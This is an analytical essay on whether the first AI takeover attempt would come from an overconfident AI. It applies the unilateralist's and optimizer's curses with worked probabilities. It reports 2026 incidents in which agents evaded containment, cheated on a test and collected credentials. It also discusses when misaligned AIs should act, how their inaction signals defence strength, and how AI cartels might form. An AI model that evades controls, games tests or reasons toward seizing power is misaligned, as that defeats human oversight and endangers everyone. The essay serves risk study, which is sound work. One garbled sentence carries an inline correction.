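# Overconfidence and the first AI takeover attempt: the unilateralist's curse and whether failures come before success

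## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain a degree of control over the world that people cannot take back. People who consider it possible disagree about whether the first AI to try would be one that could succeed or one that wrongly believed it could. There is a statistical reason to expect the mistaken one. When many systems each judge their own chances, and any of them can act alone, the first to act will tend to be one that overestimated its chances. It may then try too early and fail, and people may get a chance to respond before a more capable system tries.

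In an illustration with invented numbers, each of 100 AI systems privately estimates its chance of seizing control and would act if its estimate were above 50%. The true chance is 20% for every system, but none of them knows this, and their estimates scatter around it. Many are near 20%, some are 10%, a few are 35%, and one, through some accident of training or reasoning, is 55%. The system with the largest overestimate is the only one that acts, and its true chance of success is still 20%.

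At least one of the hundred systems can make a large error even if their average estimate is exactly right and such errors are rare. If each system independently had a one in a hundred chance of erring that badly, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### The basic terms

A takeover attempt is a deliberate action by one or more AI systems to gain control that humans could not reverse. Seizing a country's military networks and permanently locking out the officers would count, but breaking into a server to copy the answers to a test would not.

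The break-in is a real example of what people in the field call a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating on the test as a main cause of the break-in. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the AIs knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

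An AI's action threshold is the estimated probability of success above which it would act. The hundred systems described above had a threshold of 50%, but an AI that expected its developers to delete it next week might have a threshold of 5%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Overconfidence means overestimating one's chance of success on average, like a chess player who expects to win seven games in ten and wins five. The hundred systems are not overconfident as a group, because their errors cancel out, but someone who saw only the system that acted would see a large overestimate.

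That gap is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases that act, or are seen, are not typical of the whole group. The same effect occurs among people. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The page defines the effect as the tendency of every alarm about AI to come first from the most easily alarmed person, and so too early. The first AI takeover attempt fits the same structure, with the most confident AI in place of the most easily alarmed person.

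A warning shot is a visible failure or harm, short of catastrophe, that shows people a danger in time to respond. People differ on how much has to change before an event counts. Under the very strict definition in the opening post of a LessWrong forum discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had doubted or dismissed the danger. The post's example is an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before someone stops it. OpenAI used the phrase more loosely when it called its July incident a warning shot.

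The order of events matters because a failed first attempt could serve as a warning shot. If an AI that overrates itself tries first, people may see the danger and survive it, but they will learn too late if the first AI to try is capable enough to win. *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, is pessimistic: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." But it grants that a much less capable AI could cause a disaster that serves as a warning shot, and the selection argument predicts that kind of AI. The dispute is therefore over whether such an AI would exist and attempt a takeover before a superintelligence did, and over what people would learn from its failure.

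### McCluskey's argument

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, set out the argument in August 2023 in *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. McCluskey had been thinking about the common reassurance that an AGI could not conquer the world because it would depend on humans for electricity, semiconductors and so on. This dependence protects people only from an AGI that takes it into account.

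He begins with assumptions about the world in which this AGI appears. AI comes to surpass any single human in most respects through the same sort of advances that drove the field over the previous decade, at no more than five times the pace. This excludes "foom", slang for runaway self-improvement that would carry one system far past all the others. He expects at least as much variety among the AIs near the frontier as there was in 2023, so there are several contenders at once. He also assumes that AIs will not be much more risk-averse than people, though he is unsure whether developers will have much control over that or will want cautious AIs at all.

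He infers from the variety of AIs that they will vary widely in how wisely they evaluate their own abilities. He thinks it follows that an AGI that mistakenly believes it can take over the world will exist before one that can. Under "mildly pessimistic assumptions" about the leading AGIs' goals, the mistaken one will also be the first to attempt a takeover.

McCluskey thinks a very clever AGI could still be badly wrong where experience gives it little feedback. He pictures it as something like a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. He expects it to outdo the US government or Google at tasks where experience provides decent feedback, such as manipulating public opinion. But fighting a war requires models of cause and effect that are hard to test in advance, and he suspects that the first AGIs will be weak at building such models compared with their other abilities. Without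 direct evidence, one or two of them might rely on weaker grounds, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build molecular machines.

He agrees that an AGI with enough time to mature before acting would be wise enough to know its limits better than humans know theirs. But an AGI with rivals may not have that time, because another AGI with different values may act first if it waits. He adds that among humans, good calibration is not closely correlated with ability. He expects AGIs to be well calibrated about predictions they can easily test, but sees nothing that would make an early AGI well calibrated about new kinds of interactions with people.

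The feedback point seems to me-free readers of the argument the sturdiest part of it.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

The point about feedback is the strongest part of the argument, because no human or AI can rehearse a takeover and count the results. The inference that a variety of AIs will vary widely in how they judge themselves is weaker. AIs from different companies may learn from much the same data by much the same methods, so they may misjudge themselves in the same direction and by similar amounts. A hundred such systems would then behave more like one system than like a hundred. McCluskey also gives no figure for the number of contenders or the spread of their estimates, though the size of the first mover's error depends on both. The blogger titotal has explored the size of that error with simulations.

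McCluskey's gut reaction is that something like this has over a 10% chance of happening if his assumptions about the pace of progress and the number of contenders hold. He tentatively rates those assumptions as moderately likely. As an illustration, someone who gave them even odds would get a little over 5% from this route. The assumed limit on pace looks the most open to doubt, because Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, with everything then happening "faster and faster". The outcomes McCluskey lists for a failed attempt range from a useful alarm to a lifeless Earth.

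### Three claims that come apart

People who cite the selection effect often treat three claims as one: that the first AI to act is the most optimistic one, that the first attempt is premature, and that the first attempt fails. Each claim requires more assumptions than the one before.

The most optimistic AI will act first only if the systems have similar action thresholds and similar opportunities. Otherwise the first to act may be the most reckless system, or the one whose developers failed to secure it. The most optimistic AI will also be the most mistaken only if the systems' true chances of success are similar. A strong system that correctly estimates its chance at 60% will act before a weak one that overestimates its 5% chance as 30%. The unilateralist's curse is the general statistical pattern in which the most optimistic of many independent judges decides for all.

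An attempt is premature if its true chance of success is below the AI's own threshold for acting. Whether optimism makes an attempt premature depends on how capability grows. Suppose the true chance of success, *p*, is the same for every system and rises slowly as AI improves. All systems share a threshold *T*, and each misjudges its chance by some error *e*, so its estimate is *p* + *e*. A system acts once *p* + *e* reaches *T*, which happens when *p* = *T* − *e*. The system with the largest upward error therefore acts first, when the true chance is below the threshold by the size of that error. With a threshold of 50% and a largest error of 15 percentage points, the first attempt comes at a true chance of 35%.

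Now suppose that a new generation of AI raises the true chance of a successful takeover from 5% to 70% overnight. Before the jump, the most optimistic system put its chance at 20% and did not act. After the jump, that system may still be the first to act, but its true chance is well above its threshold, so the attempt is not premature. McCluskey therefore has to exclude a sudden leap in capability, because with one there may never be a period in which only overconfident systems would act.

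A premature attempt can still succeed, and at true odds of 35% it does so about one time in three. Failure is likely only if the true odds are low in absolute terms, and odds below the AI's own threshold aren't necessarily low. The distinction is hard to see in McCluskey's wording, because he speaks of AGIs that can or cannot take over the world, and an AGI that cannot will fail by definition. If ability is a matter of probability, a slightly overconfident AI is dangerous because it may act too early and still have a substantial chance of success.

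A failed attempt does not imply misjudgement either. One contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* imagines an AGI that knows it has only a 1% chance of success but gambles anyway because it has little to gain by waiting. The contributor gives roughly 5% credence to something like this happening. The attempt would almost certainly fail, even though the AGI had judged its odds correctly and, in its own view, had not moved too early.

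### Where things stand in December 2026

McCluskey wrote when AI systems mostly answered questions. Agents, which carry out tasks by using software and taking actions themselves, now run in large numbers. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) that Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent, had about 20 million weekly users in August. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, and that over 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures don't measure the number of independent judges, because many agents are copies of the same few models and are likely to share their mistakes.

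No one has observed a takeover attempt. The closest incidents came in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of test conditions and reached real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task at hand, or appear to, and were not pursuing any broader goal. OpenAI later reported that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group, which complicates that conclusion a little. But neither account describes an attempt to gain control that humans could not reverse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Even a rogue AI in that sense might want only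 to be left running.

The LessWrong essay *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* argues that the July incident was probably "score-seeking", the pursuit of a high mark from whatever is grading the AI, regardless of instructions or consequences. This is less frightening than a hidden long-term plan, the essay argues, but still not safe, because the surest way for a capable enough AI to secure its score could be to disempower the people who might lower it. On this view, an AI could attempt a takeover without having wanted power all along.

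The lack of observed takeover attempts also does not prove that none have been made. Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI capabilities. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. According to Kokotajlo, several groups of agents went rogue at OpenAI, and the company let the independent evaluator METR investigate only one of the incidents and gave it six days on site.

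## The unilateralist's curse and how far it fits a takeover attempt

A commenter on McCluskey's Bayesian Investor post thought the post's question was much like asking whether the unilateralist's curse applies to AIs considering a takeover. The curse comes from a philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In it, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any member of a group can do something that affects everyone, the group acts too often, even if every member wants only the common good.

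In one of their invented cases, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known. In a real case, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

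### The model

The paper's model has *N* agents, each able to carry out an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value *V\**, which is the same whoever carries it out and is negative if the initiative would do more harm than good. No agent knows *V\**, so each forms an estimate, *V\** + *d*, where *d* is a random error independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if its estimate is positive.

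Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, and suppose that *V\** is negative. An agent correctly holds back if its error is too small to lift its estimate above zero, which has probability *F*(−*V\**). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* agents hold back is *F*(−*V\**) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one acts is therefore

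*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1. An agent mistakenly acts only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one mistakenly acts is 1 − 0.841^4, or about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The table gives more values from the same formula.

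| True value of the initiative | 1 agent | 4 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% |

As with the hundred AI systems in the earlier illustration, no agent is biased, because each agent's errors average out to zero. The group still leans towards action because one favourable estimate is enough to start the initiative, however many of the others are unfavourable. If the true value were +1, five agents would miss the opportunity only if all five underestimated it by enough to decide against acting, which has a chance of about one in ten thousand.

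Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about group judgement. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth and its highest estimate further above it. A jury can use the average, but whether anyone publishes the HIV discovery depends on the highest estimate.

An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds an exception in a note. If errors have a maximum size, and even the largest could not make the initiative look good, nobody will act, however many agents there are. A takeover plan so hopeless that no AI could mistake it for a good one would therefore remain untried even in a world with millions of AIs. Without such a limit, the chance that someone acts rises towards certainty as the group grows, even if most members are too pessimistic.

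The model can be applied to a takeover by defining the value of an attempt as its true chance of success minus the AI's action threshold. The value is negative exactly when the attempt would be premature. If the true chance is 35% and the threshold is 50%, the value is −15 percentage points. If the AIs' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, this is the −1 row of the table. One such AI would have a 16% chance of making a premature attempt, and with five AIs there is a 58% chance that at least one would. These inputs are invented, and the 58% is the chance that an attempt happens, not that it succeeds.

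### Supposing that nobody else would act

Bostrom and colleagues think that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse without communicating. Each agent should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that it alone favours acting. Its choice changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against acting, and in that case their estimates were low, which is evidence that the agent's own is too high. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason.

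The paper calculates when agents should act on initiatives whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, with errors of the same spread. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and about 1 for each of four. To see why two agents should use 0.54, suppose that one agent's estimate is exactly 0.54 and the other agent, using the same threshold, has held back. The second estimate must then be below 0.54, and on average it is about −0.54. The two estimates are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and the best guess at the true value is zero.

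The group loses little from this caution. If four agents raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that one of them carries out an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. An initiative worth +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time.

But to set the threshold correctly, the agents need to know how many of them there are, what range of values to expect, and how large the errors tend to be. They also need to know that the errors are independent and that the others follow the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often do this in practice. An AI could do the arithmetic easily, but it would find it harder to learn how many other AIs were considering a takeover, because those AIs would have good reason to hide it.

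The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but shows that the curse depends on group members naively following their own impressions, which rational agents would not all do. The curse therefore doesn't affect every group whose members can act alone, though people often speak as if it did.

In the post's simplified version, an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of *n* agents gets a private hint that is right with probability *p*. Suppose that everyone acts on a favourable hint. An agent with a favourable hint, supposing that nobody else will act, must then suppose that all the others had unfavourable ones. The probability that the initiative is good is now

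1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 2))

With five agents and hints that are right 75% of the time, this probability is 1/28, or less than 4%. The agent should hold back, so rational agents cannot all follow the rule "act on a favourable hint".

"Never act" isn't a stable rule either, because if nobody ever acts, the others' inaction carries no information, and a favourable hint is again a good reason to go ahead. The stable solution is to act on a favourable hint only some of the time, about 15% with fifteen agents and hints that are right 75% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that someone carries out a bad initiative is then about 43%, compared with 99% if all fifteen follow their hints. As the number of agents grows, the figure settles near 42% instead of rising to certainty.

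That result is also a reason to be less optimistic about rational agents than Bostrom and colleagues are, since 42% is still a poor record. A majority vote among the same fifteen agents would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Some AIs might only partly correct for the curse in this way. Eyster and Rabin (2005) model such partial correction with the "cursed equilibrium", which *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) applies to auctions. Agents in a cursed equilibrium correctly predict how others will behave but partly fail to connect that behaviour with what the others know. An AI like this might correctly predict that no other AI will attempt a takeover this year, but not consider whether the others have seen a problem that it has missed.

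One such AI would be enough to bring back much of the problem. If three of the four agents in the earlier example use the careful threshold of 1 and the fourth acts on any positive estimate, the chance that someone carries out an initiative worth −1 rises from 9% to 21%. Most of that 21% comes from the fourth agent. The first agent to act therefore tends to be one that both happens to be optimistic and reasons badly about its own optimism. This seems the best reason to think that McCluskey's argument holds despite the objection that clever AIs would know about the curse.

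The commenter on his post still expected the effect to be weak, because developers' training methods would weed out badly calibrated AIs, such as those that lost money on the stock market. That would reduce the number of careless AIs, but an AI planning a takeover wouldn't get the daily feedback that a stock trader gets.

Copies of a single model may be better at correcting for the curse than a mixed population. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers agents that have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they can all share is also a Nash equilibrium, so no agent could do better by departing from it alone. Copies of one misaligned AI could therefore each work out the same cautious rule and have no reason to break it.

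Copies of the same AI are the most likely to have a common aim, but they also share many of their mistakes, so the formula's assumption of independent errors is weakest for them. Even copies may not have a common aim. If each wants to keep itself running, each is trying to preserve a different copy, and they may compete for the same computers.

### What stops a bad initiative in practice

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere. On the simple model, one of the world's many cities would almost certainly do it. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that any city would do so over the rest of the world's objections. Countries already have institutions for negotiating over shared problems, and negotiation makes them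 exchange information and compare estimates.

Some institutions make use of individual optimism. Armstrong imagines a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly send it on to the next stage, even though many competitors are doing the same with their own doubtful drugs, because later tests are meant to catch the bad ones. Armstrong's point is that harm need not follow when someone overestimates the benefits.

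Computer security and human oversight could serve as those later stages in a takeover attempt. If they stop nearly every attempt early, it matters less that some AIs overrate their chances. But Armstrong gives little reason to rely on them. He expects the curse to matter most for extreme and rare disasters, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He was writing about people who develop and release technology, but missing protections would help an AI acting on its own just as much.

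### Rival aims

All agents in the model share the same goal, but misaligned AIs from different developers might have very different goals, and each might regard another's victory as no better than continued human control.

The formula still applies after this change because it doesn't depend on the agents' motives. It requires that each agent can act alone, acts on its own estimate, and makes errors independent of the others' errors. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that self-interested agents can also go wrong by overestimating what an act would be worth to themselves. An AI that wants power for itself can similarly misjudge its chances of getting it.

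The claim that the group acts "too often" does not apply to rival AIs, because "too often" is relative to a shared aim and they have none. A single AI can still attempt a takeover too early, but its mistake may be a disaster for one rival and an opportunity for another.

The paper's remedy is also much weaker here. A cautious agent with a shared aim gives up little by waiting, because if the initiative is good, someone else will probably carry it out with equally good results. But a cautious AI with rivals may lose everything if one of them succeeds first. Its choice matters a great deal when a rival is about to act, so it cannot consider only the case in which nobody else would. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar pressure among developers racing to build AGI, for whom waiting is worth almost nothing if the winner takes everything. The thresholds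 of 0.54 and 1 therefore do not carry over, and AIs that fear one another might rationally adopt much lower ones.

Part of the reasoning does carry over, because all the AIs would face the same human defences. If other capable AIs have studied those defences and held back, they may know of a difficulty. How much an AI should infer from their inaction depends on why they are inactive. Suppose that 97 of 100 AIs would not attempt a takeover at any odds, because they don't want one. Only the other three AIs' inaction is then evidence of how hard a takeover is. An AI that assumed all 100 might attempt a takeover would be too discouraged by their inaction, while one that believed it was the only misaligned AI would learn nothing from it.

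### Unequal abilities

The paper also assumes that the value of the initiative does not depend on who carries it out. That is reasonable for the release of a secret, which has the same effects whoever releases it. But two AIs that attempt the same takeover can have very different chances of success, because one may have better access to computers, more copies of itself or greater skill at deceiving people.

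The formula can also cover AIs that differ in strength if each has its own true value and we multiply their separate probabilities of holding back. Suppose an attempt is worth −1 for each of two weak AIs and +0.5 for a strong one, with the same errors as before. There is a 29% chance that at least one weak AI makes an attempt and a 69% chance that the strong one does. An attempt is therefore more likely to come from the strong AI, for which it is not premature. The curse still produces mistaken attempts in this group, but an observer could no longer assume that the first attempt was one of them.

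Unequal abilities also change what a high estimate means. In the original model, all the variation between estimates is error, so if one agent is much more optimistic than the rest, its extra optimism is entirely mistaken. If true ability instead varies as much as error does, and both follow normal distributions, then on average half of the most optimistic AI's extra optimism reflects greater ability. An unusually confident AI therefore has some reason to think it is unusually strong, which weakens the case for discounting its own estimate.

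By contrast, the blogger titotal (2024) assumes in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that AIs that are worse at forecasting will probably be worse at conquering the world too. If so, the systems that most overestimate their chances would tend to be the ones least able to win. This is plausible for systems of different generations, because an older model is likely to be worse at most things. It is less obvious for systems of the same generation, where a model could be very good at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how governments would respond. Such a model would greatly overestimate its chances and still be able to do real damage.

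### A failed attempt does not settle the matter

When one scientist publishes the HIV discovery, the others' opinions about publishing stop mattering. A successful takeover would have the same effect, but a failed one would leave the other AIs in place. The number of AIs still able to act, their true chances of success and their thresholds could all be different afterwards, so the formula describes only the first attempt.

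They would not all change in the same direction. People might improve their defences, which would reduce the true chance of success. They might also search for other misaligned AIs. An AI that expects to be found soon has less to gain by waiting, so its threshold would fall too. titotal suggests that one attack could trigger more for this reason. In a story in the essay, news that an AI has been building a secret biological factory leads several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs to go rogue at once because they expect exposure, and all of them fail.

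A failure would also give every surviving AI the same evidence about human defences. Their estimates would then tend to move together, so their errors would be less independent than before. If the first attempt came close to success, they might all become more optimistic at once.

Formal work on AI takeover has not yet filled this gap. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that chooses between cooperating with humans and seizing control. It assumes that a seizure always succeeds and leaves the case of several AIs to future work. A model of the selection effect would need to include attempts that can fail and other AIs that respond to the failure.

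### Why a curse for the AIs may help people

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose careful reasoning and ways for a group to coordinate. Members can pool their evidence before they judge, or take a majority vote and accept the result. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever was most optimistic.

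The 2013 version contains an example in which such coordination is bad for everyone outside the group. Any member of a cartel of mafia bosses could destroy it by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss withdraws as soon as it seems best to him, whatever the others think. The paper adds in a note that the bosses might even believe they serve the common good, in which case a principle of deferring to one another would help keep the cartel together.

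An AI that tries to take over too early may reveal the danger and ruin the plans of more patient and capable AIs, as titotal argues. For a group of AIs that share the aim of taking over, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Human defenders would benefit from the mistake.

The mafia example also introduces a second version of the curse, in which any member can spoil a joint plan. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. Suppose five AIs have a plot that is worth +1 to them, and any of them could wreck it by confessing. With the same errors as before, each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the plot is a bad idea. The chance that at least one does so is 58%, the same as for the harmful initiative. A conspiracy that needs every member's silence is therefore fragile even if all its members would gain from it.

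titotal expects cooperation among AIs to be difficult for a further reason. Even if 90% of them were perfectly rational, the other 10% could undermine the trust that an agreement needs, because no AI could be sure which kind it was dealing with. Betraying the conspiracy might also pay well. But titotal grants that a cartel might form to suppress the irrational AIs. That would remove the careless first movers from whose mistakes people might have learned, though the cartel might itself be detectable.

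This difference between insiders and outsiders also matters for an objection to the paper. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but many people outside the government might have voted for it. One reader of the post replied that such cases violate the assumption that everyone is pursuing the same common good. An act can be a mistake by the standard of those able to carry it out and still benefit everybody else.

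However, a premature takeover attempt would benefit people only under certain conditions, because it might succeed, and even if it failed it might kill many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient AI would wait and then make one attempt with an 80% chance of success, but a careless AI tries first with a 20% chance. If the careless AI's failure changed nothing, the total chance of a takeover would rise to 84%. If the failure led people to improve their defences enough to halve the patient AI's chance to 40%, the total would fall to 52%. In this example, the early attempt reduces the total chance of a takeover only if its failure brings the patient AI's chance below 75%.

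## The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The unilateralist's curse arises when many agents could each take the same action. In the winner's curse, many bidders compete for one prize of uncertain value, and the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated it. In the optimizer's curse, a single person or agent compares many options, and the one that looks best tends to be worse than it looks. All three curses occur because the highest estimate in a set tends to be too high, even when the errors average out across the whole set.

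A takeover attempt could involve all three curses. An AI might compare several plans and pick the one with the best estimated chance of success. Other AIs might do the same, and the most optimistic would tend to act first. If they were rivals, they would also be competing for a prize that only one could win. An AI willing to move sooner, at lower odds, would resemble a bidder who offers a higher price.

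### One chooser and many options

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Optimizer's curse*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Someone must choose among three options and estimates the value of each, not knowing that all three are worth exactly zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased on its own. But the chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, and so overestimates its value by an average of 0.85.

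The average is above zero because the highest estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. With more options, a large positive error becomes more likely. The average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations for ten equally good options, about 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. Going from ten options to 100 adds less than one standard deviation to the overestimate, but doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles it. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal concludes that the more uncertain people's estimates are when they compare charities, the more they should worry about the curse.

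Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has ten takeover plans, each with a true 20% chance of success, and that the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan it rates highest will appear to have a 35% chance.

The curse is weaker when plans differ in quality, as they usually do, because a plan that really is better often ranks first without a large error in its favor. Smith and Winkler calculated how much weaker it is for three options with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in their simulation made most of the published figures too low. The table gives some of the corrected values from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), with all distances in standard deviations of the error.

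| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard deviation, the chooser finds the best option almost three times in four but still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic.

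This kind of error may do little harm to an AI that has already decided to attempt a takeover and only needs to pick a plan. It matters much more to an AI that is still deciding whether to make an attempt, because that AI must compare its best plan with its action threshold. To do that, it needs to know how good the plan is, not just that it is better than the others.

### Shrinking the estimates

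Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence. The chooser begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good such options generally are, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. If both are normal, the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate *V* has an error with standard deviation *t*, then the corrected estimate is

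*m* + (*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)) × (*V* − *m*)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and does so more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. If *s* and *t* are both 1, the fraction is one half.

Suppose an AI has ten plans whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and its errors in estimating those values have the same spread. The highest of its ten estimates will be 2.18 on average. Half of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences and half is error, so the true value of the chosen plan is 1.09 on average. If the AI halves its estimate, as the formula requires, it is right on average even though it picked the plan for having the highest estimate.

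This works because an unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the AI knows the estimate and not the true value. It needs the average true value for a given estimate, which Bayes' rule provides.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share one prior, the correction lowers the AI's expectations without changing its choice. Otherwise, it can change the choice. One reader of the LessWrong post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with the number of coins inside plus a random error. One box is labelled 50, with almost no error. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels have large errors, and the highest is 60. The box labelled 50 is therefore the best choice.

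An AI might similarly have to choose between a modest plan whose steps it has practised and a bold plan that nobody has tried. The estimate for the bold plan would contain more error, so it would rank first more often than it should. Without the correction, the AI would tend to act on the kind of plan it understood least.

However, the correction removes the bias only if the prior is right, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Suppose the ten plans vary only half as much as the AI believes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AI would halve its estimates when it should divide them by five, and its favourite plan would still look 0.52 better than it was. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the prior when results are selected because they look good. An AI planning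 a takeover would have no record of past attempts from which to learn a prior.

Some decision-makers make no correction at all. *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) criticises researchers who evaluate decisions with the same statistical model that helped them choose those decisions. The errors that made a decision look good remain in the evaluation, which often predicts substantial improvements where none exist. An AI would make the same mistake if it used the same beliefs about the world to design a plan and to estimate the plan's chance of success. A second assessment with independent errors would help, but a copy of the same AI might repeat the original errors.

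### Ten AIs with ten plans each

The optimizer's curse adds to the error of the most optimistic AI, but the combined error is less than the sum of the two effects. Suppose that ten AIs each consider ten equally good plans, and that all the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each AI overrates its favourite plan by 1.54 on average. The most optimistic AI overrates its favourite by 2.51 on average, because that plan has the highest of all 100 estimates and 2.51 is the average maximum of 100 independent draws. Adding another 1.54 for the most optimistic of the ten AIs would overstate its average error as 3.08.

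Going from one AI to ten adds only 0.97 because the AIs' favourite estimates vary less than single estimates do. The highest of ten estimates is much less likely to be very low than a single estimate is. The favourites have a standard deviation of about 0.59.

In the illustration with a true chance of 20% and errors of 10 percentage points, the most optimistic of the ten AIs would on average give its plan a 45% chance of success. With 100 AIs there would be 1,000 estimates, and the highest would average about 52%, just above a threshold of 50%, though the true chance would still be 20%.

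These figures assume that each AI makes its own errors about each plan. If all the AIs made the same error about each plan, there would be only ten separate errors, and every AI would overrate its favourite by 1.54. If the AIs shared only some of their errors, the most optimistic one would overrate its favourite by between 1.54 and 2.51.

### A common difficulty or an ability of one's own

A capable AI would presumably know about these effects and apply Bayes' rule. Whether this is enough depends on what the AI is uncertain about.

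Suppose ten AIs have one plan each, and the prior and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so each AI halves its estimate. If each AI is estimating its own ability, and the ten abilities are independent, the calculation is the same as for one AI with ten plans. The most optimistic AI's initial estimate is 2.18 on average. Halving it gives 1.09, which is also the AI's average true ability.

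Now suppose the unknown is the same for all ten AIs, such as how weak human defences are. The one true value is zero on average, and the ten estimates scatter around it. The highest estimate is 1.54 above the true value on average. After the AI halves it, the estimate averages 0.77, so the most optimistic AI overestimates its chances by 0.77 on average, even though all ten have reasoned correctly from their own evidence.

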